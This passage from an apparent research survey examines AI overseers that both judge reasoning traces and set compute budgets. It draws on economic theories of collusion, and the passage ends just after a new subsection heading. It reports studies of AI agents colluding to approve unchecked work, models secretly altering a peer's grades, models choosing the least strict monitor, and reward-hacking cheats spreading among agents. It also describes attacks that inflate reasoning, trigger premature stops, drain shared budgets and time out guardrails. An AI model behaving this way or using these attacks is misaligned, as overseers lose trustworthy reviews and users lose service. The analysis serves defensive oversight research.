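Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also switches models for safety, but in the opposite direction. Anthropic (2026) released the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, which is for general use and has added safeguards. Axios reported on June 9 that Fable 5 sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

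OpenAI used a model that reasoned more because it worried that its fast model would handle a distressed person badly. Anthropic worried that its strongest model would be too useful to an attacker, so it used a less capable one.

A reward for saving compute would have opposite effects in ChatGPT's September arrangement and in Fable 5's. In ChatGPT's, a router rewarded for savings would have tended to overlook distressed users, because sending them to a reasoning model used more compute. A classifier (a model that sorts requests) guarding Fable 5 would tend to flag too many harmless requests, because the fallback is Opus 4.8, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 costs twice as much. But flagging may not save compute if the safeguard steps in after Fable 5 has started to answer, because the system has already used compute on the abandoned response and must then generate a new one.

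Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current system, which covers Fable 5.2 as well. Separate classifiers check every request and everything the model reads. Anthropic deliberately makes the blocks broad and warns professional biologists that their requests will often be blocked. Most blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered.

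That notice makes mistakes easier to discover, because a user who sees a wrong switch can report it, while a user who is silently given a worse answer may conclude that the model isn't very good. Anthropic at first left the notice out for requests for help developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said that Fable 5 would be less effective at this work and that users would not see this happening. After criticism from researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible too.

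### What people decided and what a model might learn

ChatGPT's router shows the risk of giving one component several functions. It affected waiting times, costs, the quality of answers and, for a few weeks, which model responded to people in crisis. A company that removes such a component because it is slow or expensive also removes its safety function, unless somebody checks what will replace it. OpenAI did have a replacement, but in the company's own tests it handled some dangers better than others.

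Both cases are evidence about how companies weigh safety against cost and speed, but only indirect evidence about what training would do to an overseer. Neither shows a model learning to neglect safety to save compute, because people at OpenAI removed the router and people at Anthropic decided which requests should go to a weaker model. Both systems also choose between models, whereas an overseer in the combined role can end a trace that it is judging.

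For a direct test, researchers would train several copies of the same overseer, each with a different reward for saving compute. They would plant harmful plans late in some traces, with faint warning signs earlier, and keep a complete version of every trace. Copies with a larger reward should stop traces sooner on all tasks. It would be worrying if the copies stopped traces with warning signs more often than similar harmless ones, and if that gap widened as the reward grew.

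## Could the overseer and the overseen model collude?

The overseer and the model it judges collude when they jointly depart from the principal's interests, each doing its part because of what it expects from the other. In the coding example, the agent could help the overseer save compute by writing traces that look finished by the halfway mark. In return, the overseer could ignore signs that the agent has tampered with its tests. An overseer rewarded for saving compute can also neglect safety without any help from the agent, but that is not collusion.

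The tampering could also go unreported without the models colluding. If both learned from similar data, the overseer may fail to recognise a trick for the same reason that the agent fails to identify it as wrong. This shared blind spot would remain even if neither model could benefit from the other. A search that exploits errors in a verifier's scores isn't collusion either, because the verifier doesn't benefit from those errors.

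Adding more AI judges helps correct an error only if the new judges don't make the same one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour do not.

Economists have studied collusion between supervisors and workers since the 1980s. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that such theories apply to AI systems in which the models have private information and conflicting goals. The economists' results depend heavily on assumptions, several of which are doubtful for an overseer that controls compute.

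### Tirole's supervisor

The standard model comes from Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the next year. A principal hires a worker, whose effort the principal can't see, and a supervisor, who learns something about that effort and reports it. (Economists call the worker the agent.)

In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the employer sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the employer can observe every payment, an engineer on a fixed salary gains nothing by lying and reports honestly, so the employer can base the worker's pay on the report.

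This stops working if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The two then gain most by reporting as few faults as possible and splitting the extra pay. In this example, the reports become worthless, and the employer would do better without the engineer.

Secret rewards don't have to be money, which is easy to trace. Tirole mentions workers who reward their foreman by not striking or complaining, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. No court enforces such arrangements, so they usually depend on the two sides dealing with each other again. He therefore expects organisations to move supervisors around, bring in outside consultants, and replace a supervisor's discretion with impersonal rules. A fixed token cap is one such rule, because the overseer can't offer extra tokens in return for a favour.

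### Hard and soft information

The damage from collusion depends on whether the supervisor has to prove what she reports. She can hide *hard information* but can't forge it, but she can misreport *soft information* because nobody can check it. An overseer's report that a trace has a 90% chance of being correct is soft information. A passage it quotes from the trace is hard information if the principal keeps a separate copy to compare it with.

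*Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) adopts a model from earlier work in which collusion does no harm when information is hard. The principal pays the worker only for proof of good work. The supervisor and the worker can't fabricate that proof, so they gain nothing by colluding.

This solution carries over poorly to the combined role. In the economic model, the supervisor has a fixed chance of finding proof, but an overseer that stops a trace can prevent the proof from existing. Safety is also hard to prove, because an overseer can't point to a single passage as proof that a trace is safe, as it could if the trace contained a harmful plan.

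### When the supervisor also controls pay

Angelucci and Russo mainly study soft information, which means the supervisor can report whatever she likes. In their model, the worker chooses between high and low effort. High effort makes high profits more likely, and everyone sees whether profits are high. The supervisor sometimes learns the worker's effort exactly and otherwise learns nothing. Secret payments between her and the worker lose some of their value in the transfer.

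Suppose high effort costs the worker 10 and raises the chance of high profits from 25% to 75%. The supervisor learns his effort half the time, and secret payments lose half their value. Without a supervisor, the company has to pay the worker 20 whenever profits are high, since an extra 50% chance of 20 just covers his effort. On average it pays 15. With an honest supervisor, it could pay 20 only when she confirms high effort, which averages 10. The theory's formulas give these average costs:

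| Arrangement | Average pay to both |
|---|---|
| No supervisor | 15 |
| Honest supervisor, or hard information | 10 |
| Soft information, supervisor appointed after the work | 15 |
| Soft information, supervisor appointed before the work | 13.5 |
| Soft information, supervisor receives all the pay and pays the worker | At least 15 |

The last row most closely resembles an overseer that both judges and allocates. Because the company pays the worker nothing directly, the supervisor's report affects only her own payment, so she files whichever report pays her the most, regardless of what she has learned. The company might as well ignore her reports and pay according to profits, which it could do without a supervisor.

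A supervisor appointed after the work is equally useless, because she can no longer influence the worker's effort and only looks for the most profitable report. If she starts before the work, the company can give her a share in its success. In the example, it pays the worker 16 and the supervisor 2 when profits are high and she doesn't report low effort. Letting the worker slack would cut her chance of earning the 2 from 75% to 25%, and any bribe from him would lose half its value. She does better if she makes a deal with him in advance that encourages him to work, and keeps to it.

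The benefit is modest and depends on secret payments losing some of their value in transfer. If they lost none, the company would have to pay the supervisor 4 instead of 2, and the average cost would return to 15.

An overseer that sets compute differs somewhat from a supervisor with a payroll, because compute isn't wages and the overseer doesn't normally keep what it withholds. But if its training rewards it for savings, it does in effect keep a share. Suppose the company credits the overseer with 5 units when it stops a task and reports "finished, no problems", but with nothing when it stops a task and reports "unsure". The overseer will learn to report "finished, no problems" every time it stops a task, so the company will learn nothing from its reports.

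The early appointment also suggests a use for an overseer that follows the work as it happens. The company would have to reward the overseer for a result that the company can measure independently. For coding quality, it might use test results or customers' later corrections. It often has no such measure for hidden harm, so the theory gives much less reason for optimism there.

### Extortion

A supervisor can also extort a worker by threatening to file a false bad report unless he pays her. Extortion takes from a worker who did his job, whereas in collusion a lazy worker shares what he gains with the supervisor.

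Suppose a good report is worth 20 to a worker and high effort costs 10. If lazy workers can buy a good report for 15, they keep 5 while honest workers keep 10, so high effort is still the better choice. If the supervisor also demands 15 from honest workers, they lose 5, and laziness becomes the better choice.

Hard information limits extortion because the supervisor can't forge bad evidence. She could still threaten to hide good evidence, but Angelucci and Russo note that a tiny bonus for reporting it would remove this threat. If the overseer can end a run, the bonus would have to outweigh the compute saved by stopping before good evidence appears.

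An overseer could pressure the coding agent into writing shorter traces without threatening it. Suppose developers train the agent on the overseer's verdicts, and the overseer gives long traces bad reports whether or not they contain anything wrong. The agent would learn to write shorter traces, the overseer would collect more savings, and the company would lose evidence. This is a conjecture, but developers could check for it by comparing the overseer's verdicts on long and short traces of the same quality.

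### When delegating to the supervisor works best

Other economists view delegation more favourably. Under delegation, the principal deals only with the supervisor, who sets the worker's terms. In *Collusion and delegation under information control*, Asseyer (2020) studies a worker who privately knows what a job will cost him and a principal who can decide how much the supervisor learns about that cost.

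In his example, the worker's cost is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Suppose the job is worth 2.5 to the company. Without a supervisor, the company's best offer is 1, which the worker accepts a third of the time, for an average gain of 0.5. A supervisor who knew the cost could offer exactly that amount whenever it was below 2.5, raising the average gain to 0.67. But she could instead take a bribe from the worker to always offer the highest price the company allows, and the company would be no better off than it was without her.

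Asseyer's solution is to tell her less. She learns either that the cost is 2, or only that it is 1 or 3. The company pays 2 in total for a completed job, and she keeps whatever she doesn't pay the worker. If the worker refuses, she pays the company 1. When she knows that the cost is 2, she offers 2 and breaks even. Otherwise she offers 1, gaining 1 if the worker accepts and losing 1 if he refuses, so she breaks even on average. The company gets the full 0.67. Bribes no longer help, because any increase in the price comes out of her own share.

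In the general model, delegation is best if the supervisor can bear large losses or the job is worth little to the principal. If the supervisor can bear only small losses and the job is worth a lot, the principal should also deal with the worker directly. Asseyer attributes the disagreement among earlier papers about delegation to their different assumptions about what the supervisor knows.

Asseyer's result doesn't contradict Angelucci and Russo's, because the models differ. In Angelucci and Russo's, the worker hides his effort and the supervisor has no money of her own to lose. In Asseyer's, the worker hides his cost, and the supervisor pays whenever the job isn't done, which the company can always see. An overseer resembles Asseyer's supervisor in that developers can make a training penalty as large as they like, but a harmful plan may go undiscovered. Keeping the overseer partly ignorant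 would also be a strange policy, since a safety monitor usually does better with more to read.

### Is compute a favour?

The overseer and the overseen model could collude over compute only if the overseen model gains from getting more or less of it. People want money for almost any purpose, but a model would seek compute only if its training or goals gave it a reason to.

Training can make extra compute a burden by penalizing each token, as in *CODA* (2026). A model trained this way does better to stop once the penalty for more tokens exceeds the reward they add. A larger budget wouldn't harm it, since it could leave the excess unused, but would give it little reason to do the overseer a favour in return.

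Compute is more valuable to a model that pursues success on its task, though how much more varies. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%, slightly below its score on a medium budget. These scores measure how the reasoning budget affects performance, and a model could benefit from compute without ever acting to obtain it.

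A coding agent with a hidden plan it hasn't yet carried out would want the overseer to let it continue. One that has already tampered with the tests might prefer to be stopped early, before it writes something that reveals the tampering. Stopping early would also benefit the overseer by saving compute, so the two models' interests align most easily in this case.

An overseer that favours other models could help them without getting anything in return. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five models act with consideration for other models across seven settings. The models' behaviour was often consistent with such consideration, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of it towards their own model families. Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to give up less to do so, and an overseer that doesn't pay for compute could grant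 it while giving up very little. Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured only how the behaviour looks, since they can't easily tell what caused it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models acted to protect other models without being told to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some altered a peer's grades when they thought nobody was watching.

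### What would hold an agreement together?

Colluding models also need a reason to keep their agreement. Two models that meet once and remember nothing can't reward or punish each other later. Either model can also block an arrangement that needs both. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), a secret tool worked only if both agents activated it, and a single model that refused blocked most of the alliances other models sought.

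Two studies from late 2026 examined models that do remember. Both used a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving a complete log, but the messages are too short to carry one, so the rule requires both agents to reject. But the game rewards verdicts that match whether the work was correct.

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why this teaches agents to approve work they haven't checked. If 87% of the work is correct and a correct verdict earns 10 points, blind acceptance earns 8.7 points on average and blind rejection earns 1.3. Their agents rejected work at first, but over ten rounds both came to accept in 65.0% of cases.

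In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents reach this point and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows what happened over the next few rounds.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept after hearing that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Old agent accepts, with a new partner and no reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
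| New partner accepts, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both accept after losing all memory, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' memory sustained the behaviour, as Tirole's emphasis on lasting relationships would suggest, but bargaining seems to have played little part. The GPT-6 Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement, and the old agents mostly kept accepting unchecked work even when paired with a partner that refused to. Each seems to have learned to treat a summary as enough evidence. The principal still ends up with two models that approve each other's unchecked work, so looking only for secret deals would miss much of the problem.

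Rotating agents, the remedy Tirole proposed, therefore helps less than it might with people. When one of two GPT-6 Luna agents was replaced and the reward continued, the pair went back to accepting each other's work within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs. When both were replaced, this happened in 2 of 15 runs. Erasing only part of the memory usually failed too. Letting the agents send complete logs was the most reliable remedy. Even agents that had been approving unchecked work then read the logs, and they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

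A penalty for accepting bad work is a less reliable remedy. Let p be the chance that the work is correct. If a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ points, blind acceptance still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The better the workers are, the larger the extra penalty must be to make checking worthwhile. It has to exceed about 11 points when p is 87%, and 36 points when p is 95%.

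Luo and colleagues instead based the training reward on the evidence behind a verdict. An agent that had the log gained 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log scored 0 for rejecting and lost 1 for accepting, even if the work was correct. This training reduced mutual acceptance without evidence from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss of task success.

Neither game involved control of compute, and the agents judged each other, whereas an overseer judges another model without being judged by it. But the reward could be adapted to an overseer that also controls compute by counting a stopped trace as missing evidence. The overseer could still stop a task to save compute, but it would lose points for certifying the unwritten part of the trace as safe.

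### Judges that favour their relatives

An overseer may be too lenient with a related model even if neither has anything to offer the other. Researchers have found this kind of bias in many AI judges, but it is difficult to measure. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which also reviews earlier work, notes that simple comparisons can fail to separate this preference from bias.

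*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures AI judges' bias toward models from their own family by comparing their preferences with those of people and unrelated AI judges. Suppose people prefer a model's answer 50% of the time, unrelated judges 54%, and a related judge 60%. The related judge exceeds the human figure by 10 points and the unrelated judges exceed it by 4, so the bias is 6 points. The study found this bias in most pairs of related models.

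Models may favour their own outputs because they find them predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others that were about equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the judges' bias ratio was still 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no bias. The bias grew with output length in both areas, perhaps because long outputs are harder to assess. An overseer that lets a related model write more might therefore become more lenient towards it.

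Other results suggest that style accounts for much of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that they and other models had selected from a common list, so the sets had no writing style to recognise. The judges no longer preferred their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

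A principal can reduce the risk by choosing an overseer from another model family and removing labels, but the medical study shows that removing labels alone may do little. These judges rated finished work and had no control over compute. Letting overseen models choose their monitor may increase the risk. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that models tend to pick the monitor they consider least strict.

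### How one accepted cheat spreads

A single lenient verdict can also influence other models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code that worked around it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record if they had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier one (70% compared with 32%).

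Agents seem to have treated the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also learned a working method from the cheat, and a better reviewer couldn't undo that. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated.

Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, with none of the work labelled as accepted. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

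The results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and he notes that in another study Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. He planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts.

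The agents in these experiments never made an agreement, and their reviewer didn't control compute. But the experiments suggest that when one overseer reviews many agents, the harm from a wrong approval depends on which agents can see it. A company could limit that harm by keeping unchecked work out of shared records, including work whose reasoning the overseer cut short. Rejecting a cheat would solve only part of the problem if other agents could still read its code.

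### Can anyone detect collusion?

Messages between colluding models may look harmless, so some researchers look for collusion in the models' internal activity instead. They train probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. In published work, probes have separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that collusion probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. They then measured the chance that a probe ranks a random colluder above a random refuser, which is 0.5 for guessing. A published type of probe scored 0.46. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction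 from the model's input.

They also found that some tests had in effect revealed the answer. The agents in their experiments discussed a decision and then voted on it. A simple rule that checked who had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Monitors that read only the public discussion had little evidence, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the option there.

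Probes can still partly detect a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. When they trained the collusive goal into the models, so that no prompt mentioned it, probes scored 0.995. The second result is encouraging for cases where training has produced the goal, although the probes might have been recognising some other trace of that training.

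A detector can score well overall and still miss many attempts at collusion. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts. If the overseer and the coding agent colluded in 20 of the company's 1,000 tasks, a detector this good would catch about nine and raise about ten false alarms. It would also need access to the internal activity of both models, which a company usually doesn't have if it rents them from a developer. The company would have to run the detector separately from the overseer, since a colluding overseer could ignore the alarm or stop the run before it sounded.

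## How could outsiders exploit the stopping rule?

An outsider usually can't change the overseer or the overseen model, but they may be able to write something that one of them reads, such as a request, a web page or a file in a code library. If that text affects the stopping rule, the outsider can make a task use far more compute than it needs, make the model answer too soon, or use up a budget that other tasks share.

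Most researchers test these attacks on a reasoning model that decides for itself when to stop. Only a few have attacked a separate component that judges another model or sets its compute, so most conclusions about a component that does both are inferences.

### Wasted compute

A loop wastes compute when the verifier keeps judging the work unfinished, and attacks that cause this kind of waste are older than reasoning models. Some image classifiers can answer after any of several internal layers, and they stop at the first confident answer. *A Panda?* (2020) reports that slightly altered images removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in language models, with more complex stopping rules being more vulnerable. A sophisticated overseer could therefore be easier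 to exploit than a simple rule, although the rules in these studies worked inside a single network, not in a separate overseer.

An attacker may be able to slow down a reasoning model by controlling only a document that the model consults. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) triggered unnecessary reasoning by adding text to a source, without changing the user's question. Across nine models, reasoning tokens rose to as much as 13, 46 and 12 times the normal number on three sets of questions. On one set, GPT-5's average rose from about 560 tokens to 3,610, while its accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

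Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in *CODE*, assuming an attacker who could write to a few documents in a searchable collection. The models used 5 to 25 times the normal number of reasoning tokens, and every model's accuracy went up. A company that checks only the quality of answers could easily miss such an attack.

Attackers with more access can supply a malicious add-on or alter the model itself. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) used a malicious add-on for an AI agent and measured the effect on real bills from three providers. Token use rose to between 2 and 16 times the normal amount. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered four open models so that a hidden trigger made them run to a 4,000-token limit every time. The average time per problem rose from between 14 and 47 seconds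 to between 106 and 120 seconds, and instructions to be brief didn't help. This attack works only if a company deploys the altered model.

A separate overseer might handle some of these attacks better than the reasoning model does. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the answers barely changed, so the extra tokens added almost nothing to the chance of a correct answer. An overseer that forecast this chance accurately would end the trace, while a rule that waits for the text to look settled would let it run. But the overseer also reads the trace, so the attacker's text could distort its forecast.

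One defence is to base the budget on signals that the attacker's text can't easily influence. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning effort from the user's question alone, though they didn't test this. It is hard to judge a bug's difficulty from a request such as "fix the bug in this file", so some difficult tasks would get too little reasoning. The method also offers no protection when the user is the attacker.

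Another defence is to clean the documents first, but this can make the answers less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues had a model filter out irrelevant text, reasoning returned to its normal length for one version of the attack, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. For another version, reasoning was still six times as long as normal after filtering, and accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy was higher with paraphrased documents, at 40% to 50%. These figures are all multiples of ten, so the tests were probably small.

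Existing early-stopping methods may not help much either. In their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that the designers of these methods mostly wanted to save compute on honest requests and seldom considered an attacker.

### Why a cap alone isn't enough

A hard cap limits the waste whatever the text contains. But it can also turn wasted compute into a premature stop.

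Suppose the company caps each coding task at 20,000 tokens, twice what a task normally needs. If an attacker adds 8,000 tokens of pointless reasoning, the company loses 8 units, but the task still finishes. If the attacker adds 15,000 tokens and the model works through those first, only 5,000 remain for the real work, so the cap stops the task halfway through, before a harmful plan would show.

To cut off real work, the attacker has to add more than

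cap − tokens the task needs.

If a task would normally use 10,000 tokens, an attacker has to add another 10,000 to reach a cap of 20,000, but only 2,000 to reach a cap of 12,000. A tighter cap saves more compute under attack but makes it easier for an attacker to stop a task early. It also cuts off long but legitimate tasks.

The company can reduce the damage by recording a capped task as unfinished instead of accepting whatever answer the model gives. It could then retry the task without the outside documents or pass it to a person. Either option adds delay, and an attacker could flood the queue of unfinished tasks.

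A cap must also cover all the tokens a task uses. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool server drew agents into long series of calls, so limits on each reply missed most of the cost. Across six models, the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times. A cap on thinking tokens alone leaves a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues found that models often keep reasoning in their answers.

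*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the input and output tokens of every model call in a task. It reports that this limits the total number of tokens and leaves honest tasks largely unaffected, provided the attacker can't tamper with the counting software.

### Answers that come too soon

An attacker who wants a bad answer or a less thorough check needs the opposite failure, in which the loop stops too early. The attacker has to make unfinished work look complete to the verifier or trigger the stopping intervention directly.

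*To Think or Not to Think* (2025) reports attacks that made models skip their reasoning and give wrong answers, with success rates near 100%, but the attacker had to poison the model's training data. Other attacks require only control of the prompt. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "Think Less" attacks, to which OpenAI's o1-mini was particularly susceptible. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) examines a fault that stopped DeepSeek-R1 from giving a final answer.

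Routers are a closer parallel to an overseer that sets compute, because they are separate from the models they choose between. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found text that made routers send almost any query to the expensive model. It worked on open-source and commercial routers without making the responses worse, and filters for unnatural text didn't reliably catch it. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that instead send a query to a weaker model, or to a less secure one that complies with a harmful request. It adds that any defence must use little compute, or it would cancel the saving that justifies the router.

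A router chooses before any reasoning exists, while an overseer in the combined role also reads the trace. Attackers might not have to mislead the overseer much, because ordinary stopping signals already make mistakes. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, with no attacker involved, the model would have corrected 42.4% of the wrong answers at confidence-based stops if it had continued. An outsider could look for tasks where runs tend to stop too early. For instance, someone who had planted a malicious code library would gain if the agent installed it in the first half of a task and the overseer stopped the run before the agent tested it.

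The company could require a minimum amount of reasoning on risky tasks, however confident the overseer is. If it let the 200 tasks that handle passwords run to the end, it would give up 1,000 of the 5,000 units it saves by stopping every task halfway. But a minimum based only on length is weak, because an attacker can fill it with pointless text.

If the company chooses at random which stopped runs to finish, an outsider can't know which ones it will pick, so the checks are harder to plan around. Finishing 10% of them uses 500 units per 1,000 tasks, and if an attacker tries 20 times, there is an 88% chance that at least one attempt runs to the end. But the first attempt still has a 90% chance of being left unfinished, which may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

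### Draining a shared budget

When tasks share a budget, an attack on one can reduce the reasoning available to the rest. The attacker may need only an ordinary account. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent ten models short, natural-looking requests that led them to produce six to seven times as many tokens as normal requests did. Two detectors used together caught only 1.6% of these requests.

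Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles requests in the order they arrive and replaced up to 10% of the honest requests with malicious ones. The table shows the results at 10%.

| Cap on each response | Fall in honest requests served per minute | Share of compute used by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.7% | 57.2% |
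| 32,000 tokens | 49.8% | 64.3% |

About 10 points of each fall come from the test's design, which removed a tenth of the honest requests. The rest comes from the length of the malicious requests. Lower caps helped a lot, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for many services because they cut off legitimate reasoning. The test didn't measure that loss because its honest requests were simple factual questions.

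Limiting the number of requests is a weaker defence, because requests use such different amounts of compute. *ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that an attacker who stayed far below a typical limit of ten requests a minute could cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. A token quota addresses this more directly, but it also restricts honest users with hard problems, and an attacker can get around it by opening several accounts.

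In these experiments the other users wait longer. An overseer in the combined role could instead respond to the shortage by stopping other tasks sooner, which would reduce scrutiny as well as speed. Suppose the company has 7,500 units of compute for 1,000 coding tasks, and each half of a task normally takes 5 units. The first halves use 5,000 units, and the other 2,500 are enough to finish 500 tasks. An attacker then makes ten tasks look unfinished, and the overseer lets each use 130 units, 13 times the normal amount. Those ten tasks use 1,300 units and the first halves of the other 990 use 4,950, which leaves 1,250 units, enough to finish only 250 of the 990.

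The attacker interfered with 1% of the tasks and halved the number that the overseer reads to the end. A harmful plan in any other task now has about a 25% chance of being found instead of 50%, even though the attacker did not touch that task. A cap of 20 units per task would undo most of this damage, leaving enough compute to finish 470 of the other tasks.

The company could also guarantee a minimum level of review however many tasks come in, for example by first setting aside enough compute to finish reviewing a random 10% of them. The minimum has to be a share of tasks, because an attacker could dilute a fixed number by submitting more tasks. During a surge, the company would have to delay or refuse some work instead of reviewing it less.

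### When the overseer is the target

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked guardrails, overseer models that review each action an agent proposes and allow or block it. Text in the agent's surroundings made the guardrail reason for far too long, using 13 to 63 times as many tokens across eight models. One review took more than 12 minutes. Where several agents shared a guardrail, the attack reduced throughput by 23.3% and made the unaffected agents wait about two minutes.

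Each review had a time limit, so the system needed a rule for what to do if the guardrail hadn't reached a verdict by then. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested two options on ten online shopping tasks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Reviews that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 34 |

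When the system allowed unreviewed actions, one agent submitted a payment after ten of its reviews had timed out. Blocking unreviewed actions kept the agents from doing much of their work. More capable guardrails did not solve the problem, and some reasoned even longer because they followed the misleading text more faithfully.

A company could block unreviewed actions that it can't undo, such as payments, and allow the rest. Attackers could still prevent payments, but they could no longer get one through without review.

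These guardrails decided whether an agent could act, not how long it could reason. An overseer that controlled compute could also reduce its reviewing workload by ending the agent's run. If the overseer's training rewarded saving compute, an attack that made reviews use more compute would strengthen its incentive to stop runs early.

### When stopping sooner helps

Stopping early can also protect a model from misleading context. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that such context does most of its damage in a model's later layers. Their system takes the answer from the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer is confident enough, it discards the context and answers from the question alone.

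They choose the threshold with Learn-then-Test, the calibration method that gives a high-confidence limit on errors. The quantity they limit is

error with the context − error without it.

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong without context and 34% wrong with it, the context has added 4 percentage points of error, which is within a 5-point limit. In tests on nine tasks, the method kept the added error within the chosen limit and ran more than 50% faster than earlier approaches. The tests involved a stopping rule inside one network, with no reasoning trace and no separate overseer.

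The limit applies to an average, so gains from helpful context can offset serious harm from corrupted context. Suppose 90% of documents each lower the error rate by 10 points and the other 10% raise it by 90 points. The average change is zero, which meets any limit. An attacker can also void the guarantee by changing the mix of good and bad documents after calibration.

An overseer could adopt the fallback by rerunning a suspicious task without the outside text, though this would take extra compute. It would work for a factual question that the model can answer from memory. A coding agent needs the files it is working on, so it could drop a suspicious web page but not the code.

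## Should judging and budgeting be given to separate systems?

One reason to use a single overseer is to save compute, since a separate budgeter might have to read the trace again. A single overseer can also act faster because it doesn't have to wait for another component's verdict.

### An overseer that corrects other agents and saves tokens

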